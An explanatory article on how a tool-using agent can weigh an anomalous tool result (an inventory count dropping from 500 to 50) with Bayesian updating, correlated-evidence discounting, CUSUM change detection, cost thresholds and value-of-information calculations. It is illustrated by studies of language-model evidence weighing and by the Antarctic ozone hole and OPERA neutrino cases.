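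Published rates also depend on what the researchers counted. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the tools in its initial set had been changed or removed by the latest version. Many such changes would show up in a tool's schema or cause an explicit error, so the figure is too high as a prior for a silent source change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measured something closer to a silent change. In its census of 21,643 servers, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their name.

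### Why asking again is weak evidence

Suppose the agent repeats the call and gets 50 again. This result was certain if the stock really fell, if the tool now counts one site, or if the tool has a permanent fault. If the fault were transient, it would have cleared and the tool would have returned 500.

If half of all malfunctions are transient, the second 50 has a probability of 1 under real change, 1 under source change and 0.5 under malfunction. The weights become 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.00025, and the posteriors are 38.1%, 38.1% and 23.8%. Malfunction has gone from the most probable cause to the least probable, but the agent still can't tell whether the change happened in the warehouse or the database. More repeats can't help, because both causes would produce the same answer every time. A third call wouldn't make malfunction any less likely either, because the second call already ruled out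 transient faults.

The repeat is even less informative if most faults are permanent. If only one malfunction in ten is transient, the posteriors after the second 50 are 32%, 32% and 36%, barely different from those after the first.

A cached reply gives no evidence about the cause, because the repeated call never reaches the tool. Part of Chen and colleagues' study uses a server whose cache returns the same output whenever the inputs are the same. In the inventory example, a stored 50 would come back under all three causes, so the posteriors would stay at 30.8%, 30.8% and 38.5%. An agent that sees a 50% chance that the reply was cached should arrive at 34.0%, 34.0% and 31.9%, between those figures and the posteriors for a fresh reply.

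Filbry and colleagues state that likelihoods can be multiplied only if the results are independent of each other given the hypothesis. The second 50 does not meet this condition. The original likelihood of 0.02 was the chance that a large shipment would leave 50 units, and once it has done so, every further count will return 50. An agent could easily make the mistake of multiplying by the original likelihoods again, which would give 5.8% for real change, 58.0% for source change and 36.2% for malfunction. A third 50 would raise source change to 76%. The agent would become more and more confident without having learned anything that favours a source change over a real one.

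*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper would be a better check, but not by much if both papers relied on the same wire report. Likewise, the inventory agent gains little by checking one tool against another that queries the same database.

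Between copies and fully independent reports there are intermediate cases. If the errors of $k$ reports follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8. However many the agent collects, they will never be worth more than two.

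*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models make this adjustment. A model had to estimate a yes-or-no fact from two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. When all three reports from a source agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1 if they were copies, and 1.70 or 1.27 at two levels of dependence in between.

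Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both intermediate values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of 2.9 reports, while GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to the evidence in general. The two accurate models reasoned before answering and the other two didn't, so reasoning may explain the gap as much as differences between the models do. A real agent has a harder task because nobody tells it how strongly two tool results depend on each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models do discount exact repetitions heavily.

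Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This reduced Haiku's error when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate because it discarded two good reports out of three. An agent therefore needs to know why two results agree before deciding how much weight to give the second. Making a call with a known correct answer avoids part of this problem, because a wrong reply would reveal even a permanent fault.

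### A puzzle world with exact odds

Repeated attempts are much more informative when malfunctions occur independently on each attempt. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game that works this way. Obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit of a room, and next to each obstacle are two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest in 80% of attempts and the hammer does nothing. In a share $\nu$ of cases the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same word, "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell whether it jammed or the rule changed.

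Under a changed rule, $k$ failures of the key in a row are certain. Under the normal rule, they have a probability of $0.2^k$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the rule has changed:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

If rules change in 5% of cases, the odds of a change start at 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by five. After one, two and three failures, the odds are 5 to 19, 25 to 19 and 125 to 19, or probabilities of 21%, 57% and 87%. If rules change in 30% of cases, a single failure raises the probability to 68%.

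Suppose the player has one attempt left. The key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is the better choice when

$$\pi > \frac{0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.44$$

The threshold is below one half because the hammer always works if the rule has changed, while the key can fail even if the rule hasn't changed. Here all losses count the same, and weighting them unequally would move the threshold. With $\nu$ at 5%, a good player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

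The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, played by a scripted player that switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$ after $k$ failures. The models learned to switch at almost the same rates. For rules that changed in 5% of cases, they switched 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. Across all conditions, the switching probabilities of models that had seen a rule often were within two percentage points of $\pi(k)$ on average.

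Hedging like this accurately reflects the player's belief, but it lowers the chance of winning. By the formulas above, a player with one attempt left after two failures wins 57% of the time by always switching, but about 47% of the time by switching in only 57% of cases.

### From hedging to deciding

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A model earned 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. After training, the models switched less often when keeping the key was the better choice and more often when switching was better, even though the key usually works and training might have been expected to make them keep using it. For the 5% rules, the probability of switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and after two failures it rose from 56% to 77%. For the 30% rules, where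 one failure is reason enough to switch, it rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, the training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

As a result, the models' choices no longer show how probable a change is. After two failures, the chance that the rule has changed is still 57%. A model that switches 77% of the time at that point plays better than before, but its switching rate is a worse estimate of that chance.

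Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to switch tools when their earlier training games contained too few timely switches. To test this, the researchers mixed in games by a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the training games showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which cut the small probability the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

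The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the group. A group can help the model learn to switch only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds. Before training, the researchers calculated how many such groups to expect in a run, and this number predicted well whether the model would learn to switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 such groups, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with 80.

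Near the boundary, a run usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine. More training also helped. At the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times the usual amount of training, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. So the contrast between 1 in 23 and 1 in 232 applies to one amount of training, and the figure of 35 groups is specific to this game and training method.

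### How far the puzzle world carries over

The models in these experiments had at most 85 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run most agents, and worked only in a simple artificial language. The only ambiguity in the game is between bad luck and a changed rule. Nothing in it corresponds to a source change, and a failed attempt is always recognizable, unlike a stock count with a missing digit. Most importantly, each failure of the key is independent of the last. If a jammed key stayed jammed, the second and third failures would be as uninformative as the inventory agent's repeated calls.

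Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues briefly tested a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, which has ordinary pre-training. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After a single failure, the final version still switched tools 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% of the time for rules it held strongly. An agent that thought there was a 5% chance the rule had changed would have tried the same tool again. They couldn't repeat the reinforcement learning because the model didn't play whole games reliably enough.

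*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models saw a sequence that mostly followed a simple rule, with a few deviations. The deviations could be noise, a lasting exception, a shift in the rule or a sign of a more complex rule, and the model could accept a penalty to use a richer set of rules for its later predictions. Small networks trained on this task did so at nearly the right times. The language models reacted too weakly. With three deviations, their predictions moved only 9% to 43% as much as Bayes' rule required.

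The models used the evidence even less in their decisions. At the points where paying was the best choice, their predictions had already moved towards the more complex rule in 53% to 65% of cases, yet ten of the thirteen models never paid at those points. When the prompt stated how much they stood to gain, three reasoning models weighed it against the price about correctly. The one model that finished its reasoning without being told the gain couldn't work it out from the sequence.

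## The trade-off between false alarms and missed faults

Once the inventory agent has a probability for each cause, it has to decide what to do about the result of 50. In the simplest version, it can either accept the result and reorder, or reject it and carry on as if about 500 units remained.

### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the result is wrong. For the inventory agent, this is the chance that 50 isn't the company's total stock, whether because of a source change or a malfunction. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the loss from a false alarm and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the loss from a missed fault, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

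If the agent rejects the result, it has made a mistake only if the result was right, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. If it accepts, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Rejecting is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{missed}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Suppose disbelieving a real drop costs $600 in lost sales, and acting on a false one costs $300 in storage for units nobody needs. The agent should then disbelieve a reported drop only if the probability that it is false exceeds 600/900, or two thirds. This means accepting some results that are more likely wrong than right, because running out of stock is the more expensive mistake.

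After the first reading of 50, the probability of a source change or malfunction is 69.2%. Rejecting the reading has an expected cost of $185 and accepting it $208, so the agent should reject it. After the repeated call also returns 50, the probability falls to 61.9%. The expected cost is then $229 for rejecting and $186 for accepting, so the agent should accept the figure and reorder.

The second call was weak evidence, and it changed the decision only because the first reading had left the agent close to the threshold. If one malfunction in ten is transient, instead of one in two, the probability after the second reading of 50 is 68%, and the agent should still reject. The agent may have little basis for choosing between those two assumptions, but mistakes near the threshold cost little on average. On the first reading, the wrong choice costs only $23 more than the right one.

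### Adding up small deviations

An agent that calls the same tool every morning can also combine many readings to help detect errors too small to stand out in any one of them. Suppose the inventory tool normally returns about 500, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. If it starts to leave out ten units, each reading still looks ordinary because the drop is only one standard deviation.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the standard methods back to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum, now known as CUSUM:

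$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is how far the reading lies below the expected value, in units of $\sigma$, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at each reading. The alarm goes off when $g_t$ exceeds a limit $H$. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects increases.

With $k = 0.5$, a week with the faulty tool might look like this:

| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
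|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 492 | 486 | 495 | 483 | 490 | 488 | 479 |
| $z_t$ | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| $g_t$ | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

A Shewhart chart with the usual $3\sigma$ limits would not have raised an alarm all week. CUSUM would have raised one on the sixth morning with $H = 3$, or on the seventh with $H = 5$.

When nothing is wrong, $z_t$ averages zero, so the allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero. After a shift of $1\sigma$, the sum grows by 0.5 per reading on average. Setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to catch gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms, according to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*.

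The choice of $H$ sets the balance between delay and false alarms. If readings are independent and normally distributed, and $\delta$ is the true shift in units of $\sigma$, a standard approximation for the average number of readings until one sum raises an alarm is

$$L \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = H + 1.166$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the time to a false alarm, which must then be halved because two sums are running. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives the delay in catching a shift of $1\sigma$. With $k = 0.5$, the results are:

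| $H$ | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a $1\sigma$ shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 |
| 8 | about 9,560 | 16.3 |

JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives 465 readings between false alarms and a delay of 10.4 readings for $H = 5$, so the approximation is close. Each extra unit of $H$ adds about two readings to the delay but nearly triples the time between false alarms. Lowering $H$ from 5 to 3 shortens the delay by four readings but makes false alarms eight times as frequent.

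The time between false alarms also depends on how often readings arrive. With $H = 5$, the inventory agent would get a false alarm about every 15 months, while a plant monitor with one reading per second would get one every eight minutes.

CUSUM has no advantage for large shifts. In JMP's table, CUSUM needs 10.4 readings on average to catch a shift of $1\sigma$, while the Shewhart chart needs 44. For a shift of $4\sigma$, CUSUM needs 2.0 and the Shewhart chart needs 1.2. The drop from 500 to 50 is $45\sigma$, so the agent doesn't need a running sum to notice it.

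### Choosing the limit

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, formulated the trade-off mathematically. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, he judged a rule by its average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favorable moment and after the least favorable readings. Among rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rare. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure. These results assume independent readings with known distributions before and after the change.

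Most of this theory fixes an acceptable rate of false alarms and then minimizes the delay. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) instead fixes the delay and minimizes false alarms, which suits an agent with a deadline. If an undercount does serious damage after nine days, the table suggests an $H$ of about 4, although some individual delays would still be longer than nine days.

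A third option is to choose $H$ by cost, which SAS, another maker of statistics software, lists as "economic design". Suppose faults of $1\sigma$ begin on 0.7% of mornings and each false alarm costs $100. If an undetected fault costs $10 a morning, the expected cost per morning is about $2.13 at $H = 3$, $1.18 at 4, $0.94 at 5 and $1.15 at 8, so 5 is the cheapest of the four. If an undetected fault costs $100 a morning, 3 is the cheapest. These figures are invented too, but as with the earlier threshold, a more expensive missed fault justifies a more sensitive alarm.

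### Delay and false alarms on a real machine

Klymenko compared three detectors on recordings from the water-circulation rig, this time from 33 experiments in which people had disturbed the valves and pumps. The first was Klymenko's own method. The second was a rolling z-score, which flagged any reading more than four standard deviations from the average of the last 300. The third was a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $H = 8$, which relearned the normal level from 40 readings after every alarm.

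| Method | Experiments detected | Median delay | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-score | 33 of 33 | 35 s | 11 |
| Klymenko's method | 32 of 33 | 15 s | 46 |
| Restarted CUSUM | 33 of 33 | 5 s | 179.5 |

The faster a method was, the more false alarms it raised. Part of the CUSUM's speed may be luck, though. It raised a false alarm somewhere on the rig about every 20 seconds, and alarms that frequent will often go off by chance just after a real disturbance begins.

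The CUSUM also did far worse than theory predicts. With $H = 8$ and one reading per second, the approximation gives one false alarm every 2.7 hours per sensor, or about three an hour for eight sensors, but Klymenko counted nearly 180. This is probably because the rig's normal readings wander, which violates the assumption of independence, and because 40 readings give only a rough estimate of the normal level. An agent's tools are no more likely to meet the theory's assumptions, so the false-alarm rate of any such rule needs to be measured on the tool's own history.

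Some of these false alarms may have been real changes. Klymenko's method raised 92 of them in these experiments and attributed 80 to the process. Klymenko describes those 80 as changes in the rig's level that the dataset doesn't label, but still concludes that the method raises alarms too often for unattended use.

A better method can detect more faults while also raising fewer false alarms. Klymenko's method detected 96.3% of the simulated events with 0.22 false alarms per hour, while the restarted CUSUM detected 82.0% with 9.6. On the rig, however, Klymenko's method no longer beat the z-score on both measures, doing better on one and worse on the other.

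### A correct alarm with the wrong cause

In change detection theory, a false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed. If the inventory really falls to 50 and sets off the alarm, the alarm is correct. It leads to a false alarm in the sense used for agents only if the agent then blames the tool and disbelieves the drop.

Engineers call attribution "isolation", so they call this second mistake a false isolation. In *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as controlling both the rate of false alarms and the probability of false isolation. They credit Nikiforov with extending Lorden's framework in this direction in 1995. The usual approach starts with a list of possible changes, each with its own distribution of readings, and uses a rule to decide when to stop and which change to name.

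Raising $H$ reduces false alarms but can't distinguish a real drop from an undercount of the same size, because both produce the same readings. Waiting longer before naming a cause can help when the causes leave different patterns, but the benefit levels off. When Klymenko shortened the period for gathering evidence from 40 readings to 20, the share of detected events with the correct cause fell from 91.2% to 88.7%. Lengthening it from 40 to 80 gave 91.0%, so the extra delay did not improve accuracy.

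False isolation can also change the agent's decision about the 50. The calculation above assumed that rejecting a wrong result costs nothing, but the agent still has to respond to the fault. After the first reading, malfunction is the more probable fault, at 38.5%, so the agent files a repair request. But the real cause has a 30.8% chance of being a source change, in which case the request wastes a technician's time and nobody looks for the other nine sites. If that mistake costs more than $75, the expected cost of rejecting rises above $208, and ordering the stock becomes the cheaper choice.

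### The Antarctic ozone hole

A story about NASA seems to show what happens when software rejects unusual data too readily. In the popular version, NASA's computers threw away satellite readings of very low ozone over Antarctica because they looked like errors. The agency found the ozone hole in its old data only after Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had announced it in May 1985.

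*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two NASA scientists who worked on the data, gives a different account. The software estimated ozone from ultraviolet measurements using 21 standard atmospheric profiles. These covered ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The software couldn't reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them.

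Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints a letter in which McPeters says that the limit was 180 units and that the software kept the flagged data. The limit was reasonable when NASA set it. Encoding or transmission errors spoiled some of the instrument's measurements, which numbered about 50 million a year, and nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983.

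Processing ran about nine months late, so the readings from October 1983 reached the team in the middle of 1984 (accounts vary between June, July and August). The team noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags and first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. They soon ruled that out and looked for ground measurements.

The only suitable station with data available to the team was at the South Pole. It reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The team had good reason to trust the station, so the comparison made the satellite's correct reading look less credible. The station later withdrew its figures, which were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

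New data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference planned for the following August, and the British paper appeared before the conference took place. As the popular version says, the software treated the low values as suspect and NASA published second. But the software didn't delete the values, and the NASA team noticed them before the British announcement. McPeters traces the myth to a colleague who hadn't worked directly on the data and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

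Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman took a harsher view. A reader's comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman says that the software flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody was told how much was flagged. The conference summary supports NASA's account because it predates the British publication. Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups more than overconfidence in algorithms. In October 1983, for example, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm low readings at Halley, a British station, but his letter went to a center that didn't run the satellite instruments.

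The British scientists also had to tell real changes from bad readings. Farman explains in Norton (1999), *Interview of Joseph Farman*, that ozone in the Antarctic spring normally rose and fell with the air temperature at a certain height. If ozone jumped and the temperature didn't, the team checked the original notebooks for copying errors. They too spent some time deciding whether the low values were real before publishing.

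Because of its false alarm, NASA lost several months and was not the first to announce the ozone hole. The damage was limited because the software had kept the flagged readings, so the team could process them again with profiles extended to lower values. Schmidt thinks that, without Farman, one of the other groups would have reported the hole soon enough to have a similar effect on the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

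### Why the threshold depends on the action

NASA's team could hold back a surprising reading without losing it. For an agent too, the harm from a false alarm or a missed fault depends on what it does with the reading. The next table compares three actions based on the same reading of 50, which has a 69.2% chance of being wrong. The harm figures are again invented.

| Action | Cost of disbelieving a real drop | Cost of acting on a false one | Threshold | Decision |
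|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 450 units, no returns | $600 | $300 | 66.7% | Reject |
| Order 450 units, cancellable for a small fee | $600 | $20 | 96.8% | Accept |
| Cancel customers' orders for lack of stock | $200 | $4,000 | 4.8% | Reject |

An agent with a fixed threshold of two thirds would get the second row wrong by refusing to place the cancellable order, at an expected cost of $185 instead of $14. After the second 50, with the probability down to 61.9%, it would start to cancel customers' orders, at an expected cost of about $2,480, compared with $76 for leaving them alone.

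No other fixed threshold would solve this. A threshold low enough to protect the customers' orders would make the agent reject almost every unusual reading, even when believing the reading risks only a small fee. The costs can also change while the action stays the same. If the supplier starts delivering overnight, so that disbelieving a real drop costs $100 instead of $600, the threshold for the first action falls from 66.7% to 25%.

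The agent therefore needs to keep its estimate of $p$ separate from its decision, which the puzzle-world models no longer did after reinforcement learning. An agent trained that way for low-stakes, reversible actions may trust its tools too readily when the stakes are high, and its behavior alone wouldn't reveal the estimate of $p$ needed to correct this.

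## When a verification call is worth its cost

So far, the inventory agent has had to accept or reject the 50 straight away. It could first make a verification call, which is an extra call to check whether to trust an earlier result. Verification calls take time and money, and some create new risks, so the agent needs a way to decide when to make one.

### The value of information

Decision theory values a check by the loss it can be expected to prevent. The value of information is the expected loss of the best choice now, minus the expected loss of the best choice after the check, averaged over the answers the check might give:

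$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] \;-\; \sum_r P(r)\,\min_a E[L(a)\mid r]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $L(a)$ is the resulting loss, and $r$ is a possible answer. The agent should make the check only if $V$ outweighs all the check's drawbacks, including fees, delay and any risk.

After the first 50, the chance of a real change is 30.8%. If a false alarm costs $600 and a missed fault costs $300, rejecting the result is the best immediate choice, with an expected loss of $184.62. A check is worth at most that much, because even certainty could only reduce the loss to zero.

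Suppose the agent repeats the call, and half of all malfunctions are transient.

1. The tool returns 500 in 19.2% of cases, which is half of malfunction's 38.5%. The agent then knows that the 50 was wrong, rejects it and loses nothing.
2. The tool returns 50 in the other 80.8%. The chance of a real change rises to 38.1%, so accepting becomes the better choice, with an expected loss of $185.71.
3. The average loss is 0.192 × 0 + 0.808 × 185.71 = $150.00.
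4. The repeat is therefore worth 184.62 − 150.00 = $34.62.

A known-answer probe is a verification call whose correct answer the agent already knows. Suppose staff have just counted 300 units of another product by hand across all ten sites, and the agent asks the tool about that product. If the tool now counts only one site, it will not return 300. The probe detects only the half of malfunctions that are permanent, because transient faults have cleared by the time it runs.

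1. The answer is wrong in 50% of cases: 30.8% from source changes and 19.2% from permanent malfunctions. A shipment of the first product wouldn't affect the count of the second, so the agent can rule out a real change. It rejects the 50 and loses nothing.
2. The answer is right in the other 50%. A real change now has a probability of 61.5% and a malfunction 38.5%. Accepting has an expected loss of 0.385 × 300 = $115.38, and rejecting 0.615 × 600 = $369.23, so the agent accepts.
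3. The average loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 115.38 = $57.69.
4. The probe is therefore worth 184.62 − 57.69 = $126.92, allowing for rounding.

Both checks take one call, but the probe is worth more than three times as much as the repeat because only the probe can expose a source change.

The agent's choice of product also matters. If the 300 units are spread evenly across the ten sites, a one-site count and a dropped digit both give 30. The agent would know to reject the 50 but not whether to report a fault or look for the other nine sites. A product with 120 of its 300 units at the first site would be better, since an answer of 120 would point to a source change and 30 to a lost digit.

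### Checks that are worth nothing

A check that returns the same result whatever caused the observation, such as a repeated call that only reaches a cache, has no value. The agent makes the same choice it would have made without the check, with the same expected loss, and has used an extra call.

A check can also shift the probabilities without changing what the agent should do, in which case its value is zero. If only one malfunction in ten is transient, for example, the agent should reject the result whether the repeat returns 50 again or 500.

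Two sources that draw on the same upstream data count as one. Suppose the company has a sales dashboard and a stock report that both read the inventory tool's database. If only the tool is broken, the dashboard will show 500, and under the other two causes it will show 50. Checking the dashboard is worth $92.31. The stock report would be worth the same if the agent checked it first, but after the dashboard it adds nothing because it will show the same number.

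The next table lists the main kinds of check. Its values assume that half of all malfunctions are transient, that somebody announces every source change, and that the independent source and the person are always right.

| Check | What it separates | What it leaves open | Value after the first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the call | Transient malfunctions from everything else | Real change, source change or permanent malfunction | $34.62 |
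| Reading timestamps or change notices | Announced source changes from the other causes; a timestamp can also expose an old copy | Real change or malfunction | $69.23 |
| Known-answer probe | Source changes and permanent malfunctions from real changes | Real change or transient malfunction | $126.92 |
| Independent source, such as a separate log of shipments | Real changes from the other causes | Source change or malfunction | $184.62 |
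| Asking a person who can inspect the shelves and the database | All three causes | Nothing, if the person is right | $184.62 |

The person's answer is worth no more than the information in the log here because these losses leave out the cost of a wrong repair. Getting the answer probably costs much more than checking the log, though. If the answer takes a day and a day's delay costs $200, the agent should choose without it.

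### Checking in sequence

The agent can choose each check after seeing the result of the previous one. If the probe returns a correct answer, the only possible explanations left are a real change and a transient malfunction, and repeating the original call would tell them apart. The repeat is worth $34.62 on its own, but $115.38 after this probe result.

The agent makes fewer calls on average if it starts with the probe. It then needs the second call only half the time, which comes to 1.5 calls, compared with 1.8 if it starts with the repeat.

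Few checks are this decisive. For noisy evidence, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories. In a version that includes the prior odds, the agent starts with the odds $O_0$ of a real change against a wrong result and updates them after every independent check:

$$O_n = O_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_i \mid \text{real change})}{P(r_i \mid \text{wrong result})}$$

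The agent keeps making verification calls while the odds $O_n$ satisfy $A < O_n < B$. It accepts the drop as real once the odds reach $B$ and rejects it once they fall to $A$.

Suppose the agent asks staff, one at a time, whether the shelves look emptier than yesterday. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the drop is real by four and a "no" divides them by four. The odds start at 4 to 9, and the agent stops asking when they reach 19 to 1 in either direction. It will believe the drop once it has three more yeses than noes (odds of about 28 to 1) and disbelieve it once it has two more noes than yeses (1 to 36).

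On average this takes 3.6 questions and leads to the wrong conclusion 2.9% of the time. If the agent always asked seven people and went with the majority, it would be wrong 3.3% of the time and ask nearly twice as many questions. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The result assumes that observations are independent, but repeated calls to one tool usually aren't.

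Like the cost threshold, the bounds should depend on the action. For the order without returns, the agent should act once the odds of a real drop exceed 1 to 2, so one "yes" is enough to change its decision. To cancel customers' orders, it needs odds above 20 to 1, which takes three "yes" answers.

A check can also be worth more when an action can't be undone. If the agent can cancel its own order for $20, ordering immediately has an expected loss of $13.85, so no check is worth more than that. If it can't cancel, the limit rises to $184.62, even though the reading and the probabilities are the same. Wrongly cancelling customers' orders costs $4,000, but the limit there is only $61.54 because leaving the orders alone is fairly safe. If checks cost more than that, the agent should leave the orders alone.

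Valuing one check at a time can make an agent stop too early. After two yeses, the odds are 64 to 9 and the agent would place the order without returns. One "no" wouldn't change that decision, so asking just one more person has no value on its own. But two noes would change it, and the option to ask up to two more people is worth about $2.63.

### The OPERA neutrino measurement

In 2011, physicists had to check a far more surprising reading. OPERA, a detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from CERN, a physics laboratory about 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 million nanoseconds. According to Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, the OPERA team originally reported that the neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds sooner than light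 would have, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of roughly 8 nanoseconds each.

OPERA's measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light by 24 parts in a million was unlikely to reflect a real effect. In 1987, neutrinos from a supernova had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. But a real effect would have overturned basic physics, so even expensive checks were easy to justify.

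Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a paper the team later corrected, describe the main ones:

- The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the satellite time link between the laboratories, and its German counterpart tested the link again with portable equipment.
- A survey measured the distance to within 20 cm, which corresponds to 0.67 ns.
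- The team compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong beams with weak ones, and found no significant differences.
- For two weeks in October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses about 3 ns long instead of 10,500 ns, so the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and OPERA obtained only 20 usable events.

The short pulses tested whether the statistical analysis had caused the early arrival, and the neutrinos still appeared to arrive early. But *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out that OPERA took both these data and the earlier data with a badly connected cable. The rerun was like a repeated call to a tool with a permanent fault.

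The check that found the fault was closer to a known-answer probe. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. The team had measured its delay as 40,996 ns in 2006 and confirmed this in 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was about 73 ns longer. By mid-February they had traced the difference to the cable, which let too little light through and so delayed the electronics. After they reconnected it properly, the delay returned to its old value. Remeasuring the fibre needed no beam, so it probably took much less effort than the rerun, as well as being more informative.

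The team also found that the detector's master clock ran slightly fast. This made some neutrinos seem up to 74 ns late, which offset part of the cable's effect. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, well within the uncertainty.

Finding a bad connection in December 2011 left open whether it had been there since 2009. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) answered this in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, using data from OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 m away. In about 1,200 days of shared running, 306 particles from cosmic rays had crossed OPERA and then LVD. From August 2008 to December 2011, the time difference between the detectors was shifted by 73 ± 9 ns compared with the periods before and after. Either detector could have caused the shift, so the researchers also compared LVD's three clocks with each other and found them stable.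 The fault had therefore affected all the neutrino data. This measurement didn't depend on the beam, the distance to CERN or the time link between the laboratories.

ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso, recorded seven neutrino events during the rerun. It used the same beam and satellite time link as OPERA but had its own fibre calibration. Antonello and colleagues report that the neutrinos' travel time differed from light's by 0.3 ns, with uncertainties of 4.9 ns (statistical) and 9.0 ns (systematic). If ICARUS had agreed with OPERA, an error in the shared time link could have explained both results. Its disagreement suggested that the error lay in equipment the two experiments didn't share. Those seven events revealed more about the fault than OPERA's 15,223 because all of OPERA's events depended on the same cable.

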